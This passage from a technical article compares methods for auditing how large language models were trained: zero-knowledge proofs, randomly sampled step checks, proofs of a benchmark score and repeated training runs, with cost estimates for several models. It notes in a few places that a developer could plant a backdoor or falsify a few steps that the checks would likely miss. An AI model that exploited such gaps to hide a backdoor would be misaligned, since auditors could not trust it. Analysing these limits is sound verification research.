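The models are also simpler than R1 and Beam, which activate only part of their network for each token. For R1 and Beam, a prover would also have to show that the right parts were activated, and none of the training benchmarks covers this.

Proving time also depends on hardware and software. When Xia and colleagues ran the public code of zkLLM on their own machines, one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds, which comes to about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. Sun and colleagues had reported 10 minutes for that model. The public code also accepted a proof after Xia and colleagues had altered the weights, because it did not tie the weights to the proved claim, so a complete prover might be slower.

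A more basic problem is that DeepSeek and Reflection trained in floating-point arithmetic, while these proofs certify a computation in integers. The rounding differences are tiny in a single forward pass but accumulate over thousands of updates, so training in integers would produce somewhat different weights from those the developer released. The developer would have to train in the prover's arithmetic from the start or use a proof that tolerates small deviations at each step. Akgül and colleagues take the second approach for adapters and report 2 to 3 percent higher perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) in their fine-tuned models.

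Better provers will make proving faster, though single improvements often help little. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's software, and the proving time only went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because the speedups and slowdowns canceled out. Specialized chips and the matrix units of existing GPUs look more promising, but researchers have tested nearly all of these designs on generic benchmarks rather than language models.

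If a prover could handle training steps at the rate Attestable reports for generated text, proving Beam's RL would take 140 to 310 million H100-hours, 20 to 40 times as many as the RL itself. Proving R1's RL run would take 0.7 to 1.5 million H100-hours, fewer than pretraining its base model took.

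## Proofs whose cost does not grow with the length of training

Proving every step of Beam's RL would take billions of GPU-hours, and leaving out pretraining cuts the total by only a factor of two or three. In some designs, the developer instead proves a random sample of steps, or proves only a fact about the finished model, such as its score on a test. The number of proofs then doesn't depend on how long each stage was, so the compute ratio $r$ matters much less.

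### Proving a random sample of steps

The idea of sampling is older than large language models. Balan and colleagues describe two early systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that prove only randomly chosen training iterations. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a version for pretraining the largest models. It works like this:

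1. Before training, the developer commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
2. During training, the developer's GPUs compute fingerprints of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer publishes them in a chain in which each link depends on the one before.
3. Devices on the cables between the machines take their own fingerprints of the traffic.
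4. Once the chain is complete, the auditor reveals the random number, which determines the steps to check.
5. For each of these steps, the developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step and proves that the results match the published fingerprints.

If the developer knew the random number earlier, it could limit its cheating to steps that nobody would check. The devices on the cables make it harder to publish a consistent chain for a training run that never took place.

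The auditor also samples within each step. In Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a single matrix product over 2,048 tokens can have 33.5 million entries. The auditor picks 4,605 of them at random, and the developer proves only those. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the chance that the sample would include none of the wrong ones would be $0.99^{4605}$, or about $10^{-20}$.

Sampling makes it practical to prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, whereas the step-by-step provers replace it with integer arithmetic. Because of rounding, the result of a long floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, so the usual shortcuts for checking a whole matrix product fail. The prover has to follow each sampled sum addition by addition, which would be infeasible for all 33.5 million entries.

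Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking all layers of one training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. That estimate is for 2,048 tokens, but a pretraining batch can hold 4 million. Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so by the paper's cost formula, checking a full batch would take more than fifty times as much work. The auditor could instead check a random slice of 2,048 tokens from each selected step. The sampling calculation would then apply to slices instead of whole steps.

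### How many checks an auditor needs

If a fraction $f$ of the steps is false and the auditor checks $k$ steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

With $f$ at 1 percent, 459 checks are enough for a 99 percent chance, whether the run has 50,000 steps or 5 million. Rarer cheating is much harder to catch. For a run of 100,000 steps:

| False steps | Chance that 459 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
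|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 459 |
| 100 | 37% | about 4,500 |
| 10 | 4.5% | about 36,900 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 99,000 |

As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge, a single false step would therefore usually go undetected. How much this matters depends on the kind of cheating. A developer that skipped half of the declared training, or added a large undeclared dataset, would have to falsify many steps, but planting a backdoor might take far fewer.

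At 14,000 dollars each, 459 checks of all layers would cost about 6.4 million dollars. The paper's suggested budget is 326,000 dollars for a training run that costs 100 million. It includes ten checks of all layers, which would find a false step 10 percent of the time if 1 percent of steps were false. Most of the chance of detection comes from 10,000 checks of single operations, at up to 12 dollars each. These would almost certainly find a false step if the false steps were wrong throughout, and would find one about 55 percent of the time if each was wrong in only one of the model's 126 layers.

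Undeclared training data are cheaper to detect. A developer could add undeclared texts to a batch and still carry out every later operation correctly, so the auditor has to check the batch itself against the committed dataset. Checking 459 batches would cost at most about $5,500.

An auditor who samples training steps and wants the same assurance about both stages has to sample each stage separately, because a single sample of the whole run would rarely include steps from a short last stage. Covering both stages takes 918 checks, while covering only post-training takes 459. If a check takes the same work in both stages, $S$ is 2 for the checks, whatever the compute ratio. For DeepSeek-V3, $S$ was 530 with full proofs.

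### The overhead during training

The developer has to prepare for the checks throughout training, and this overhead does grow with the compute covered. Most of it comes from making the arithmetic repeatable. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so a repeated step gives slightly different results and would not match the fingerprints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixed the order of addition while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Training slowed by 1.6 percent with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent with texts of 8,192.

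For Llama 3.1 405B, computing the fingerprints adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which brings the total to between 2 and 10 percent. Nobody has run the full system at any scale, so this total is an estimate. It could be too low for long rollouts, because the slowdown comes mostly from attention and grows with the length of the text. It also leaves out fixing the order of additions when each layer is split across several GPUs, as developers usually do with large models. That could add another 6 to 10 percent, although the GPUs may be able to do other work during much of the delay.

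Limited storage restricts when the auditor can check the training. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. Under the proposal, the developer keeps copies from only the last 100 steps. The auditor must therefore check each stretch of training before the developer deletes its weights, or the developer must be able to recompute old weights exactly from occasional checkpoints.

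If the same overhead applied to Beam, covering its 3.2 million GPU-hours of pretraining would take another 64,000 to 320,000 GPU-hours. Leaving pretraining out would save that amount, worth at most about 640,000 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. The formula for $S$ still gives a saving of a factor of about 1.5, but the number of GPU-hours saved is about ten thousand times smaller than with proofs of every step.

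### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their overhead with a factor of about 500,000, which they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). That factor is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, given in a footnote, for running a finished model, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe it as a training overhead. Baker and colleagues took the 803 seconds that zkLLM needed to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model and counted the pass as one token. They multiplied this by the 668 tokens per second that ordinary software generates on the same type of GPU, which gives about 536,000.

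The 803-second proof covers 2,048 tokens, however, as Xia and colleagues note in their comparison of proof systems. Correcting for this gives

$$\frac{803 \times 668}{2048} \approx 262.$$

The factor of 500,000 is therefore about 2,000 times too high. The corrected value is in line with the slowdowns of other provers.

A full proof with a slowdown of 1,000 would still add about 10,000 times as much overhead as sampling, which adds 10 percent. But sampling gives a weaker guarantee, because it leaves nearly all operations unchecked, while a full proof covers every one.

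### Whether pretraining is still the largest block of compute

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system for pretraining dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They chose pretraining partly because, they write, it "remains the largest single block of training compute", though they cite no source. The claim holds by a wide margin for DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Olmo 3. For Beam, it is false when compute is measured in GPU-hours and may be false when measured in FLOP. So the claim is still true of many models, but it can no longer be assumed for the developers that invest most in RL.

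Their other reason is that every post-trained model starts from a pretraining run, so "if pre-training is not verifiable, nothing downstream is". This is overstated, because a stage-wise proof is still informative when the base model's origin is unknown, though it can't rule out a backdoor from pretraining.

The design's restriction to dense models is at least as serious as the missing RL stage. It can't yet cover any stage of training for DeepSeek-V3, Beam or either generation of Inkling, because these are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. To cover such models, the developer would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove that they followed from the router's scores.

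For RL, the developer would also have to commit to the reference model, the grader and the random numbers used for sampling. The random numbers would let an auditor reproduce a rollout exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program checks the answers.

If this worked, sampling would help even more with rollouts than with updates. Beam's RL had roughly 100 million rollouts, but 459 random checks would be enough to catch a developer that falsified 1 percent of them. Proving those 459 would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, based on the rough estimate of one day on an A100 for a 72,000-token rollout with a 7-billion-parameter model. The auditor would also need to check the sandboxes for only those rollouts. With asynchronous RL, the developer would also have to record which version of the weights generated each part of a rollout.

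The basic technique is also untested, since nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a language model in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, even one with only a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest milestone and expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. Their protocol doesn't yet prove that the starting weights were random, so a developer could secretly pretrain a model elsewhere and present its weights as the start of a new run.

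The design needs fewer checks if a regulator only wants to know how much compute a run used. The devices on the cables can count the training steps, and the commitments to the weights show whether the model is larger than declared. The paper puts the cost of such an audit at $15,000 to $25,000. The developer can also promise in advance to stay below a compute limit or to do no RL, and each sampled proof then checks that promise. The same method, if extended to RL, could confirm the compute ratios that developers now publish without proof.

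### Proving a score instead of the training

A proof can also leave out the training entirely. zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, certifies how well a finished model performs. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable scores. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer then runs the model on these texts and proves that the committed weights produce the score it reports.

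The proof covers one forward pass per text and no training steps, so it takes the same amount of computation whether RL used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining or four times as much. On an A100, proving a text of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second.

These times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, run on artificial data with the dimensions of real models. Part of the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model is interpolated between measured sizes. Liang and colleagues have not timed a complete proof for a real model. The times also exclude the commitment to the weights, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models but can be reused in all later audits.

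A single text would give a noisy score. A thousand texts of 512 tokens would take only about 36 GPU-hours to prove for the 13-billion-parameter model. Longer texts would take more GPU time per token, because softmax already takes 56 to 64 percent of the proving time at 512 tokens.

A proof that the model scores well does not show which data the developer used, how much compute the training took, or whether the developer copied the weights from someone else. It also does not rule out a backdoor that none of the test texts triggers. Liang and colleagues state that their protocol does not bind the model to the backward passes of training.

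Testing the finished model can partly answer some questions about training. A rightsholder could choose a passage from a book as the test text. An unusually low prediction error would suggest that the model had memorized the passage, but a normal error would not prove that the book was missing from the training data. The developer could also commit to both the base model and the finished model and prove that the finished model scores better. This would be evidence that post-training had an effect, and would take roughly twice as much work as proving one score.

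Prediction error is a poor measure of success for a model like Beam, which is meant to finish long tasks in few tokens. Testing that ability would require proving that the model generated a whole session and that its tools responded as claimed. zkLLMPoT's benchmarks don't cover such proofs. The computation needed for the proof would grow with the length of the test sessions, but still not with the length of training.

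### Repeating the training

The oldest alternative to a proof is to run the training again and compare the results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has an auditor do this only when a client suspects the developer of cheating, which is why the method is called optimistic. The developer and the auditor both store fingerprints of the weights at regular intervals. If their final weights differ, a binary search finds the first interval where the fingerprints do not match, and a judge repeats only that interval.

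This works only if honest parties get identical weights on different GPUs. Earlier schemes accepted small differences between weights, and researchers found ways to forge the records. Srivastava and colleagues trained in higher precision, rounded the results, and recorded the direction of rounding wherever two GPUs might round differently. The auditor then reproduced the training exactly for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The developer's training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

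*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to larger models and reduced the judge's work. Two or more companies run the same training. If their results differ, the protocol narrows the dispute to one step and then to one operation within it, such as a matrix product. The judge repeats only that operation. To make the results match, Verde fixes the order of additions on every GPU, which made a Llama model with 1 billion parameters take about 60 percent longer to run. Two such runs take about 3.2 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run.

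The compute needed to repeat a run grows in proportion to the run's length, unlike the number of sampled checks. Leaving out pretraining therefore saves the same share of the work as it would with full proofs, if pretraining and post-training have the same overhead. The table applies each method to Beam as if the method could handle Beam's architecture and RL. For repeated training, it includes the slowdown of the original run and one repetition at Verde's speed.

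| Method | Extra GPU-hours, RL only | Extra GPU-hours, both stages | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step, at VeriLoRA's rate | 2–4.4 billion | 6–8.4 billion | 1.9–3 |
| Repeating the training once | 16 million | 23 million | 1.5 |
| Preparing for sampled checks, at 2–10% | 0.14–0.71 million | 0.21–1.03 million | 1.5 |
| Proving a score on 1,000 texts (for a model with 13 billion parameters) | 36 | 36 | 1 |

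The third row excludes the checks, whose number is fixed. The first row is calculated from FLOP and the next two from GPU-hours, which explains most of the difference between their saving factors.

Repeating all of Beam's training would cost about 46 million dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour, which is a lot for an audit but hundreds of times cheaper than proving every step. The main obstacle is secrecy. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor needs the weights, the data and the full training procedure, which a zero-knowledge proof is meant to hide. The client also has to trust that at least one auditor is honest. Allen and colleagues list which optimistic method to use for training as an open research question, and consider the difficulties greater for training than for running a finished model.
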